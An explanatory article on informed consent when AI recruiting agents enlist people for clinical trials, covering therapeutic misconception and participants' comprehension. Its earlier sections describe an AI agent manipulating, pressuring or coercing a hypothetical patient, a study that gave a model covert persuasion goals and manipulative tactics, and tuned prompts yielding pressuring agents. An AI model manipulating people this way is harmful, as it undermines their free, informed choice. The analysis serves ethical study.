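# Preventing persuasive AI agents from undermining informed consent in recruitment

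## What informed consent requires and how AI agents recruit people

Informed consent is agreement by a capable person who has received the relevant facts, understands them and chooses freely. Doctors need it before most invasive treatment, and researchers need it before enrolling someone in a study. The modern requirement goes back to the Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging the doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners during the Second World War.

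Until recently, recruiters were human, but since 2024 start-ups have built conversational AI systems that phone or text people about clinical trials, check whether they qualify and book their first appointment. A recruiting agent is a conversational AI system that invites people to join a study or buy a service, or that explains the offer and asks them to agree. Its operator is the organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions, such as a drug company with a trial to fill, a recruitment firm or a seller.

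### The five parts of consent

Bioethicists often divide informed consent into five elements, which the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* lists as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Much of the detail comes from the 1979 Belmont Report, in which a US national commission set out the ethics of research on people. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has put the report online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

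Competence, or capacity, is the ability to make the decision. An unconscious patient lacks it, and someone with dementia may lack it even if they sound fluent on the phone. Someone else must then decide for them, though the commission held that the person's own objections still count unless the study offers a therapy they can't get elsewhere.

The commission's list of what researchers should disclose covers the procedure and its purpose, the risks and hoped-for benefits, any alternative treatment, and the freedom to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. How much detail to give is harder to settle. The commission rejected doctors' customary practice as the standard because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. It suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure isn't necessary for their own care and is deciding whether to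 help further knowledge. It also held that researchers must never withhold information about risks to win cooperation and must always answer direct questions truthfully.

Lying is the most obvious failure of disclosure, but a true statement can mislead just as well, such as a grim prognosis given in Latin terms that the patient can't follow. Philosophers disagree about milder forms of steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. The entry leaves open whether the patient's consent is still valid.

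A person can also receive all the facts without understanding them. Many participants don't grasp that they may get a placebo (a dummy treatment), or that a trial is meant to produce knowledge and not necessarily to benefit them medically. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when someone still understands poorly after a decent explanation. Some think the person hasn't really authorised anything. Others think the consent is valid if the researcher gave them a fair opportunity to understand. If opportunity is enough, a recruiting agent can give a clear summary, invite questions and stop there. Otherwise, someone has to check what the person understood. The Belmont Report assigns that duty to the investigator and makes it more demanding as the risks grow.

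Agreement is an outward act, such as a signature, and it covers only what the person agreed to. Someone who answers "sure, go ahead" when a voice agent asks whether a coordinator may call back has agreed only to a phone call. If the operator records that answer as willingness to join the trial, the operator still doesn't have consent to the trial. Refusal is less demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a "no" to an intervention in one's body often stands even when the person lacked the information for a valid "yes".

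That leaves voluntariness, which depends on how the agent goes about winning agreement.

### One trial, five offers

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and it can be honest or manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason.

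An invented case helps to keep the neighbouring terms apart. Ana has frequent migraines. A six-month trial, with eight clinic visits, is comparing a new pill with a placebo, and half of the participants will get the placebo. In an earlier study 10 of every 100 people on the pill had nausea bad enough to make them stop. An agent rings Ana, and could put the offer to her in any of these ways:

- *Honest persuasion* gives relevant facts and sound reasons, with the goal in the open. The agent tells Ana all of the above, explains that it is calling for the drug's maker, which needs volunteers, and argues that her taking part could help later patients.
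- *A nudge* changes how the options look without removing any of them or changing their cost. The agent gives the same facts, except that it tells her 90 of every 100 people had no nausea bad enough to make them stop, and leaves her to work out the other ten.
- *Manipulation* works by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. The agent leaves out the placebo. When Ana hesitates, it remarks that her children must be tired of seeing her in bed.
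- *Undue influence* is an offer or pressure, short of a threat, that distorts a person's judgement about whether to agree. Ana has mentioned that she is behind with the rent, and the agent offers her $10,000 if she agrees before the call ends.
- *Coercion* is a threat to make someone worse off unless they agree. The agent tells Ana that her headache clinic will drop her as a patient if she declines.

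Honest persuasion leaves Ana's consent intact, but manipulation, undue influence and coercion spoil it. Nudges are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with "a 90% survival rate" than one with "a 10% fatality rate". Defenders of nudges reply that a doctor has to put the number one way or the other, so choosing the wording can't be manipulative in itself. The entry compares this to a crowded subway car, where a passenger can't help bumping into people but has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes.

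There is also no agreed definition of manipulation. One influential account defines it as hidden influence. That covers the failure to mention the placebo and probably the flattering percentage, but not the remark about Ana's children, since guilt trips are usually easy to notice. Another version requires only that the *intent* be hidden. This fits recruiting agents rather well, because Ana may realise that the agent is trying to recruit her but not know that it has been instructed to fill twelve places by Friday. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and treats distinguishing it from legitimate influence as an unsolved problem.

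The other borders are also unclear. The commission listed a threat to withdraw health services as an example of *undue influence*, although most philosophers would class the threat to Ana as coercion. The label matters little for her, and US research rules name both coercion and undue influence. The commission also thought it impossible to state exactly where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. So an operator can ban lies and threats, but someone has to judge framing and emotional appeals case by case, and reasonable people will disagree.

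### How an operator's goal reaches the conversation

A recruiting agent runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text so that it can answer questions and hold a conversation. The model takes in text and continues it, one word or fragment at a time. On a phone call, other software turns the caller's speech into text and reads the model's reply aloud.

When the model favours one trial over another, the preference usually comes from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the software supplies to the model along with the conversation. The person on the call normally can't see it. A prompt for Ana's call might contain a summary of the trial, the eligibility questions, a rule against giving medical advice, and a line such as "aim to book a screening visit before the call ends". That line can affect how the model answers a question about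 nausea, even though the question has nothing to do with booking.

Akbulut and colleagues used this channel in nine studies with 10,101 people. They set up Google's Gemini 3 Pro to argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, and did not tell participants about that goal. One system prompt told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. Another gave it only the covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The second prompt is more instructive here because a recruitment firm might write something close to it in good faith, giving the agent a target and forbidding it to lie. Even then, the person would not know what the agent is for.

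Operators can also steer the agent in other ways. They choose which documents the model can consult, so if they leave out a safety report, the agent can't use it to answer questions. They can also try several prompts and keep the one that books the most visits, which can produce a agent that pressures people even if nobody asked for that. Trial sponsors influence the agent's role too. Tran Le, co-founder of the recruitment start-up Grove AI, told MedCity News (*Startup to Acquisition in 2 Years*, 2026) that sponsors now specify in their protocols which tasks the agent should do and which to leave to humans.

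### Where recruiters use AI in 2026

Recruitment for a trial has six steps: finding candidates, first contact, eligibility questions, explanation, the request to agree, and retention. AI is used much more in some of these steps than in others.

Researchers have tested AI recruitment tools most on finding candidates, where software compares medical records with a trial's entry criteria. Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, cite a meta-analysis of ten studies in which such tools reached over 80% accuracy against human screening. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in a heart failure trial, the RECTIFIER tool scored between 97.9% and 100% on 13 criteria, while trained staff scored between 91.7% and 100%. In everyday practice, coordinators still do much of the screening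 by hand, as *Translating evidence into practice* describes, and Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, notes that little evidence comes from real operations. These tools affect who is invited to a trial, but they don't talk to patients or influence how the invitation sounds. In the MAPS-LLM trial, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025) presented, AI screened the records and study staff made the enrolment calls.

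Commercial recruiting agents handle first contact and eligibility questions. Grove's voice agent, originally named Grace, calls people who have agreed to receive more information, or takes their calls. It identifies itself as an AI acting for Grove's customer, according to MedCity News, and works through the screening questions in a few minutes. By early 2025 it had dealt with over 70,000 patients and scheduled 7,800 in-person appointments, according to McKay's *Grove AI Raises $4.9M to Reduce Clinical Trial Enrollment Times with AI*. Hippocratic AI bought Grove a year later, and Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026) reported more than 10 million patient interactions in the previous year, with more than 50 mid- and late-stage trials. An interaction could be a single text message, so this isn't a count of people. Delfa, a London competitor, also reports more than 50 live trials. One of its customers,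 a network of trial sites mostly in Texas, uses it as the "first line of contact", according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup Speeding Up Clinical Trials With Voice AI*.

CT:IQ's *Using Artificial Intelligence in clinical trial recruitment* (2025), an Australian guide for trial sites, accepts chatbots for initial screening but lists drawbacks: chatbots lack emotional sensitivity, they collect health details alongside names and phone numbers, and some people will prefer to deal with a human.

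Deployed AI agents already explain trials informally, because any agent that asks screening questions will get questions back. An investor in Delfa who tried a call was impressed by how the agent discussed the entry criteria. Using AI to deliver the formal consent explanation is mostly a proposal, and Knapen and colleagues list it among the things AI *can* support. Patients also ask general-purpose chatbots that no sponsor controls. Jackson (2026), a recruitment consultant, argues in the column *When A Clinical Trial Surfaces In An AI Chat, What Happens Next?* that these chatbots are becoming the first place patients get an explanation of a trial, ahead of the sponsor's own web page.

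AI chat and search tools are now starting to carry advertising. OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, labels them as sponsored and says they don't influence the answers. In February 2026, Clinical Leader reported that ChatGPT would not carry health advertising, including ads for trial recruitment, for the time being. Google has started a limited test of healthcare ads in its AI Mode search. EMARKETER expects these ads to stay within general wellness and disease awareness (*Healthcare ads enter Google’s AI Mode in limited test*).

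Humans still mostly do the asking for consent. Munjal Shah, who runs Hippocratic AI, told Fierce Healthcare that for certain steps a human has to be the last one to verify enrolment. Upstarts Media describes Delfa's AI as enrolling people, but the results it reports are about reaching and booking them. Today's agents usually ask people to agree to an appointment. However, people may have half decided to join because of what the agent told them by the time a coordinator brings out the consent form. A proof of concept automates the whole process, and researchers were due to present it in October 2026 in NIH Collaboratory's *An End-to-End Agentic AI Platform to Automate Clinical Trials* (2026).

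The use of AI agents for retention, or keeping people in the study, is mostly at the planning stage. Shah has suggested calls that remind participants to take their medication, and in July 2026 Grove still listed agents for the period after enrolment among its future projects. In *Administering in-trial interviews using an AI chatbot*, Byrom (2026) tested a chatbot for exit interviews on one mock participant in a role play. Retention deserves attention even so, because participants are free to withdraw at any time, and an agent instructed to keep them enrolled could make it harder for them to leave.

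### What the operator needs and what the person needs

Grove's customers are drug companies, contract research firms and trial sites. Patients pay nothing and set no instructions. Qian cites industry estimates that a sponsor loses between $600,000 and $8 million in revenue for each day enrolment is delayed. The wide range suggests these are rough guesses, but even the lowest figure would cover the cost of many phone calls. The operator needs enrolments, which can conflict with Ana's need for a fair account that might well end in her saying no.

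Human recruiters have the same conflict of interest, but an instruction given to an AI agent applies to every conversation at once, and there is no individual recruiter who might feel uneasy and soften the pitch.

The two interests sometimes overlap. Jackson argues that vague recruitment is bad business, since people who misjudge the visits and blood draws fail screening or drop out, and replacing them mid-trial is expensive. That seems right for misunderstandings that participants will soon discover. But the operator has much less reason to correct a belief that never causes trouble, such as Ana's idea that the researchers picked this pill because it suits her.

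Customers are in a different position from research participants because sellers are allowed to persuade them. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether advertising manipulates people. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought it did, and Robert Arrington replied that it very seldom does. But hardly anyone expects an advertisement to be neutral. In most markets, a seller may make the best honest case for a product without mentioning competing products or checking whether the buyer understood. A researcher seeking consent has to mention alternative treatments, disclose the risks and make sure the person understands them. The commission required this because participants volunteer for risks they don't need to take, partly for other people's benefit.

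Recruiting agents make the two standards hard to keep apart. Hippocratic AI, which now owns Grove's trial recruiter, also talks of AI sales representatives that would call on doctors. Even a single trial call starts close to marketing and ends by leading up to consent. Jackson describes awareness, clarification, comparison and "objection handling", a sales term, collapsing into one conversation. If Ana says she is worried about nausea, a seller would try to get past the worry, while a researcher would have to make sure she understood the risk of nausea.

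## Therapeutic misconception, or mistaking a study for treatment

Ana's idea that the researchers picked the new pill to suit her is a therapeutic misconception. She has mistaken a study, which exists to produce knowledge, for treatment designed around her. An accurate explanation doesn't reliably prevent this. The researchers who first described the problem found it even in people who could explain well how their study worked.

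The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues Loren Roth and Charles Lidz began interviewing participants in psychiatric studies in the early 1980s. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, an account of a lecture Appelbaum gave in 2021, describes one interview with a college-educated woman of 25 who had joined a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the study was meant to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups and said that assignment was random and double-blind, so neither she nor her doctor would know what she was taking. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, but "I hope it isn't by chance", and supposed that each person would get the medication they needed. She correctly defined "random" as a lottery but, after thinking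 aloud, concluded that this study wasn't using one.

This woman had the information but didn't apply it to herself. Some writers on consent call applying it to oneself "appreciation", to distinguish it from understanding.

Misunderstandings like hers are common. In 1987 Appelbaum's group reported that, of 88 participants in psychiatric research, 60% didn't know that assignment was random, 50% thought their doses would be adjusted to their needs, and 44% didn't realise they might get an inactive placebo. *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004) found the same problem in trials for many other conditions, after some researchers had objected that psychiatric patients were bound to be confused.

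### Where a trial departs from personal care

In ordinary care, a doctor chooses a drug for the patient, changes the dose if it causes problems and adds a second drug if the first isn't enough. A trial restricts these choices for good scientific reasons. Random assignment stops researchers from giving the new drug to the patients they expect to do well. A placebo group shows how people fare without the drug. Blinding keeps the hopes of patients and doctors from biasing the results. Fixed doses and limits on other medicines make it easier to tell whether the drug caused any difference. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, point out that some of these procedures might be unethical in routine care because they prevent doctors from tailoring treatment.

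For Ana, this means an even chance of spending six months on a dummy pill. If the real pill made her sick, her own doctor might halve the dose, but in the trial she might have to either stay on the full dose or drop out.

The clash is sharper in phase I cancer trials, which test a new drug's safety and look for the highest dose that people can tolerate. In the traditional design, three patients take a very low dose. If they come to no serious harm, the next three take a higher one, and so on. A patient's dose therefore depends largely on when they joined. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) note in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* that many participants may get too little of the drug for it to work.

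Lidz, Albert and colleagues (2015), in *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?*, think that people who have heard all this still expect personal care mainly because patients and researchers start from different frames, rather than because of poor disclosure or incompetence. Researchers see a trial as a way to test whether a drug works, while patients want to know what to do about their illness and so interpret each new fact about the trial as a fact about getting better. If they're right, giving patients more facts won't help much.

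The setting encourages patients to see a trial as personal care. In *Therapeutic Misconceptions and Misestimations in Oncology*, a guide for trial nurses, Scott (2013) imagines Mrs S, who has newly diagnosed advanced breast cancer and is sure that her doctor would only offer her what was best for her. That assumption would be sensible in most of her dealings with doctors. *Therapeutic misconceptions*, a 2025 article for surgical teams, warns that the misconception is more likely when the treating doctor is also the investigator who seeks consent. Researchers' wording can also contribute. Appelbaum thought that researchers rarely or never set out to deceive anyone, but he noticed that they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials acronyms such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL.

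Doctors can make the same mistake. Heynemann and colleagues describe an audit of requests at one US centre to enrol patients who didn't meet a phase I trial's entry criteria. The most common reason given, by far, was to let the patient benefit from treatment.

*More than one and less than many* (Birko and Zawati, 2026) draws on the literature on trials in children for a deeper objection to the idea of a therapeutic misconception, which assumes that research and care have different aims. Some ethicists deny this and hold that a doctor's duty to the patient comes first even in a trial. Many of the 30 Canadian paediatric researchers in one interview study seemed to see their work roughly that way. A parent who believed that such a doctor was putting the child first would be right. The objection is fair about doctors' motives, but even a devoted doctor can't change the random assignment, and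 a parent would still be wrong to believe that nobody will get a placebo or that the dose will follow the symptoms.

### Misconception, misestimation and hope

Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, complained that people were using "therapeutic misconception" for almost any mistake a participant might make. They distinguished it from two related concepts using three invented patients with advanced colon cancer who volunteer for the same phase I trial. Earlier trials of this kind suggest a 5% chance of benefit.

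Mark has the therapeutic misconception because he thinks that the trial is meant to find out how well the drug shrinks his tumour, and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. Susan knows that the trial is meant to find the highest safe dose, and that her dose may be too low to work or high enough to make her very ill. Yet she calls the trial low-risk and puts her chance of benefit at around 30%. Horng and Grady call this therapeutic misestimation, which means overrating the benefit, underrating the risk, or both. It can occur in someone who knows they are in a study. Thomas understands the trial's purpose and the odds, and hopes to be one of the 5% who benefit. His optimism does not undermine his consent.

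Mark's error is usually the most serious, in their view, because he is agreeing to something other than what is being offered. They would sometimes tolerate it after honest attempts to correct it, for example in a late-stage trial that closely resembles normal care. Whether a misestimate matters depends on its size and on the person. A cellist who thinks a drug carries a 10% risk of hearing loss, when the risk is 90%, hasn't made a meaningful choice. They suggest Susan's mistake might be small enough to tolerate. That seems generous, since she overestimates her chances sixfold. Heynemann and colleagues report that other ethicists also dispute that misestimation is the less serious problem.

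Judging whether a patient has misestimated the chance of benefit also requires a correct figure, which changes over time. Heynemann and colleagues cite three reviews of phase I cancer trials run through the US National Cancer Institute. Tumours responded in 4.2% of patients in 1974–1982, 10.6% in 1991–2002 and 12.2% in 2000–2019. A patient who guessed 12% would have been far too hopeful in 1980 and about right forty years later, if a response on a scan counts as a benefit even though it may not mean a longer or better life.

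Hope is harder to distinguish from error in a real interview than in an invented one. When a researcher asks patients how confident they are that the drug will help them, they may be trying to sound positive. The ASCO Post's *Patient expectations of benefit in early phase trials* describes a study that tried to avoid this problem by also asking what proportion of patients would benefit, a question that gives patients less reason to sound hopeful. Their answers were still higher than past results would justify, so a wish to sound positive doesn't fully explain their optimism.

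In *Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials*, Jansen and colleagues (2016) distinguished general optimism about life from unrealistic optimism, a bias about the particular trial. Only unrealistic optimism was independently associated with therapeutic misconception. So a recruiter has no reason to discourage a patient's general cheerfulness, but should worry if the patient thinks the usual odds don't apply to them.

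### How common it is

*Therapeutic misconception in psychiatry research* (Thong, Foo and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review, found rates of the misconception between 12.5% and 86%. Patients and trials differ, but much of the disagreement in this field is about which questions to ask participants.

The best-known high estimate of therapeutic misconception comes from Pentz and colleagues, who studied 95 patients in phase I cancer trials in 2012. They found the misconception in 68% of patients, counting anyone who answered that the trial's purpose was to benefit them. They also found that 89 of the 95 misjudged the risks or benefits. According to Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions*, 59 patients put their chance of personal benefit at 70% or more.

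Critics suspected that patients were misreading the questions used to measure therapeutic misconception. Someone with cancer who is asked "Is this trial mostly intended to help you?" may think the question is about why they joined. Kim, Wilson and De Vries (2015) tested this in *Could the high prevalence of therapeutic misconception partly be a measurement problem?* by giving an online sample of laypeople a description of a phase I trial for the nerve disease ALS. Of those who gave the answer that normally counts as a misconception, 91.4% had misread the question. Among those who read it as intended, only 2.5% got the trial's purpose wrong. In *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*, Kim argues more broadly that most seriously ill people join trials hoping to benefit and naturally talk about that, but "this doesn't mean they do not know what they're getting into".

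The first check used laypeople reading a vignette, but Pentz's own group then repeated it with real patients. In *Reassessing the measurement and presence of therapeutic misconception in a phase 1 setting*, Abernethy, Campbell and colleagues (2021) asked 98 patients what the trial was mostly intended to do, and then whether they had taken that question to be about their own reasons for taking part or the official purpose of the research. Only 12% definitely had the misconception, which makes the group's earlier figure of 68% very hard to defend. The 12% is a minimum, though, because the team couldn't classify another 24.5% who were unclear about one or both questions. Someone who can't tell whether a question is about their own motives or the study's purpose may not fully understand the difference.

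In *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception* (2016), a reply to another paper from Kim's group, Appelbaum rejected the idea that the high rates were due to measurement error and pointed to dozens of studies from around the world.

His group had by then built a standard measure. Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, started with 28 statements and tested them on 220 trial participants at four US medical centres. Ten statements survived. Participants rate their agreement with each, and the total runs from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning more misconception. The statements cover three beliefs:

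- *Individualisation*: the study gives everyone the type and amount of treatment that fits their needs.
- *Benefit*: a researcher's most important task is to make sure that the research helps the people in it.
- *Purpose*: the study exists to give each participant the best treatment available.

The critics' objection could apply to the benefit statement, since a participant could agree with it as a view of what researchers *ought* to do. The other two statements are harder to misread.

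Psychiatric News reports that 50.5% of participants showed the misconception on at least one of the three dimensions: 35% on benefit, 24.5% on individualisation and 15% on purpose. The purpose figure is close to Abernethy's 12%, which suggests that the two camps disagree less than it seems. Perhaps one participant in seven or eight misunderstands the official purpose of a trial. More expect the trial to adapt to their needs, but a question about purpose can't detect that, and the woman Appelbaum's group interviewed in the 1980s would easily have answered one correctly.

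The definitions and results look like this side by side:

| Study | People | What counted as a misconception | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 interviews, in Psychiatric News | 88 in psychiatric research | Expecting assignment to follow one's own needs | 40% |
| Appelbaum and colleagues, 2004 | Participants in trials for many conditions | Expecting individualised care, or an unrealistic chance of benefit | 62% |
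| Pentz and colleagues, 2012 | 95 in phase I cancer trials | Saying that the trial's purpose was to benefit them | 68% |
| Scale study, 2012 | 220 at four centres | Any one of the three beliefs | 50.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2015 | Laypeople online | Wrong purpose, among those who read the question as intended | 2.5% |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 2021 | 98 in phase I cancer trials | Wrong purpose, after a check on how they read the question | 12% |

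The 2004 definition includes unrealistic hopes of benefit, some of which Horng and Grady would call misestimation. That alone pushes the figure up.

*Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 170 trial participants at a Beijing cancer hospital, in which 91.2% mistook clinical trials for standard treatment and 80% thought that trial drugs wouldn't cause severe side effects. More than half also said that their doctors had offered no alternative to a trial. Patients who hear of no other treatment can understandably mistake the trial for treatment, so some of the misconception probably comes from local doctors failing to disclose alternatives.

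### Changing the frame

If Lidz and colleagues are right about frames, the remedy is to explain what trials are for before describing a particular one. Christopher and colleagues, including Appelbaum and Lidz, tested this in a randomised experiment in 2015 and 2016.

The researchers recruited 154 patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression. Each considered an imaginary trial for their own illness, modelled on real ones. The 80 people in the control group watched a narrated slideshow of the usual consent information on a tablet. The other 74 watched a 12-minute animated presentation about how research differs from care, then the same slideshow.

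It began by explaining that researchers run a trial because they don't know whether the new treatment is better. It then explained why chance decides who gets which treatment and why the researcher can't influence that. After covering the limits on doses and other medicines, and the blinding of patients and doctors, it told viewers that all these features are there to make the results valid, not to improve anyone's care.

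Everyone then filled in the ten-item scale. The control group averaged 30.9 and the reframing group 24.9, a gap of 6 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.0), or roughly two or three answers changed from wrong to right. The reframing group's average is 26.4 in the paper's abstract, which would shrink the gap to 4.5, slightly under the 5 points the team had chosen in advance as meaningful. The average is 24.9 in both the results section and its table, so the 6-point gap is probably correct. People with less education generally scored higher, but the presentation seemed to help at every level of education.

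The presentation also taught almost exactly what the scale tests, and people took the test straight afterwards. The result shows that patients can learn the difference between research and care in 12 minutes. It doesn't show whether they would still apply it to themselves a week later, when a real doctor is offering a real drug.

Recruiters had long worried that correcting the misconception would leave their trials with too few participants. Christopher and colleagues asked people whether they would join a hypothetical trial if they had to decide right now. In the control group 56.3% said yes, against 52.4% in the reframing group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result doesn't justify the conclusion in Appelbaum's 2021 lecture that the worry about recruitment appears unwarranted. The team hadn't designed the study to detect a change in willingness, and with groups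 this small the results are compatible with a fall of around 20 percentage points or a modest rise. Agreeing to join a hypothetical trial also commits people to nothing. More encouragingly, people who would join and people who wouldn't had almost identical misconception scores, 27.9 and 27.8. If the misconception were what made people say yes, their scores should have differed.

### A recruiting agent that talks about the patient's illness

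Any conclusion about AI recruiting agents is an inference, because Christopher and colleagues tested a recorded presentation and the older studies examined human recruiters.

Imagine that Ana tells the agent her migraines are ruining her weekends. It says how exhausting that must be, asks how often they come and what she has tried, and offers to see whether the study is right for her. A few questions later, it tells her the good news that she's a match. The agent hasn't lied, because "right for her" means that she meets the entry criteria, but Ana could easily think it means that the pill suits her kind of migraine. The call also follows the order of a medical appointment, with symptoms, then questions, then a recommendation. If the frame account is correct, the call encourages Ana to adopt the personal frame before she hears how the trial works, and a later sentence about placebos may help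 her as little as it helped the woman who hoped it wasn't by chance.

Warmth may be harmless. An agent could sympathise with Ana and then tell her that nobody will choose her pill to suit her, because nobody yet knows whether the study pill works and a computer will decide who gets it. It could say this before the screening questions, the order Christopher and colleagues used, although they didn't test whether the order matters. It could also ask how she thinks her pill will be chosen, which is the question that exposed the problem in the 1980s, rather than whether she understands that assignment is random.

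An operator could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign callers to hear either the sympathetic opening alone or the same opening followed by a two-minute explanation of why the trial exists. It could then compare the two groups' scores on the ten-item scale and the number in each who book a visit. The results would also be better evidence on the recruitment worry than the choices 154 people made about imaginary trials.

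## How much people understand when they agree

Therapeutic misconception is only one way participants misunderstand a study. They may also not know that they can leave, what the drug could do to them or who will see their records. Researchers use quizzes and interviews to measure comprehension, meaning what people can show they understand rather than what they say they do. On most topics, between half and three quarters of trial participants pass.

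### What participants know about their trial

The best overall figures come from a 2015 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 103 studies. These studies covered 135 groups of trial participants, or of parents and guardians deciding for a child. The researchers left out simulated studies with healthy volunteers and studies of new ways to explain a trial, so the results describe ordinary practice.

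| What the person had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Joining is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
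| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Success is uncertain (no therapeutic misconception) | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Participants understood their rights best. Three quarters knew that joining was voluntary and that they could leave, perhaps because neither point required learning a new idea. Only about half understood randomisation and placebos, the two features that most clearly separate a trial from ordinary care. Ana would probably know that she could quit, but there is only about an even chance that she would know her pill was chosen at random.

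Two thirds of participants counted as understanding the risks, but only 54.9% could name one. Some people seem to know that a trial has risks without being able to say what they are.

These figures are rough. Each row draws on a different set of studies, from 15 studies on placebos to 79 on the freedom to withdraw, and results varied widely between studies. We also can't tell from the rows how many participants understood everything, though it's unlikely to be much more than half.

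Less educated participants were less likely to understand randomisation, placebos and the freedom to withdraw, and critically ill participants were less likely to be able to name a risk. Participants in phase I trials knew more about the risks than those in later phases, but less about the study's purpose. The researchers found no improvement on any topic over 30 years. They suggested that understanding might already be as high as it could get, that trials might have become harder to explain, that investigators might not have tried hard enough, or that the analysis might have been unable to detect a change.

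A 2024 update by Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, reported that only 4.8% of participants understood placebos, but the journal later retracted it. According to PLOS One's *Retraction* (2025), the editors were concerned that someone might have manipulated the publication process, which called the validity of the results into question. The 4.8% figure is therefore not a reliable finding, and the update doesn't change the conclusions drawn from earlier evidence.

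*The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), is a sounder second source. It found that more than half of participants understood that joining was voluntary and that they could leave at any time, but only a small minority understood placebos, randomisation, risks and side effects. These findings are worse than the 2015 result, though participants again understood their rights better than the trial's design.

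Individual trials can depart from this pattern. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, a 2025 study, questioned 80 men who had joined or declined a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80% knew about the randomisation, but fewer than half gave correct answers about the trial's risks or about the treatment being unproven. Random assignment to surgery or radiotherapy is probably hard to overlook, whereas men might well assume that a hospital would offer only treatments known to work.

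### Three versions of the same consent form

Part of the problem is that consent forms are hard to read. US forms are written, on average, at an 11th-grade level, for readers aged about 16 or 17, while 54% of US adults read below a sixth-grade level. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting the forms would help.

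The researchers started with the 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug. For the medium version, they cut repetition, used simpler words and shorter sentences, put the risks in tables and drew timelines of the clinic visits. The short version followed a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one version online while imagining they were patients considering the trial. Everyone then answered the same 14 comprehension questions without being able to look back at the form.

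| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Right about randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Likely to join | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

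People who read the medium form got about two more questions right than people who read the long one. The three-page short form had the easiest language but did no better overall than the long form, so brevity alone doesn't seem to explain the medium form's advantage. The short form may have left out too much, since 14.5% of its readers wanted more information about the study procedures, compared with 2.9% of the long form's readers. Emanuel and colleagues changed the wording, layout and length together, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

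The gain also makes it less likely that understanding has reached a ceiling, although the participants were healthy people considering a trial they couldn't join. The medium form didn't improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, who are among the people plain language is most meant to help.

The bottom row, which sponsors may look at first, shows that fewer people said they were likely to join after reading either of the simpler forms. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the team had chosen the sample size to detect differences in comprehension, so the study could have missed a real drop in willingness. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, a 2026 review, found one trial that tested an easy-to-read form in actual recruitment, with 226 participants. Recruitment differed by three percentage points, which could easily be chance.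 A plainer form probably doesn't reduce the number of volunteers by much, but nobody has shown this with much precision.

### Why people feel better informed than they are

Readers of the long form got a third of the questions wrong, but 93.2% of them felt well informed. Readers of the medium form did much better on the questions but felt only slightly better informed. If Emanuel and colleagues had only asked people whether they felt informed, they would have concluded that all three forms worked equally well.

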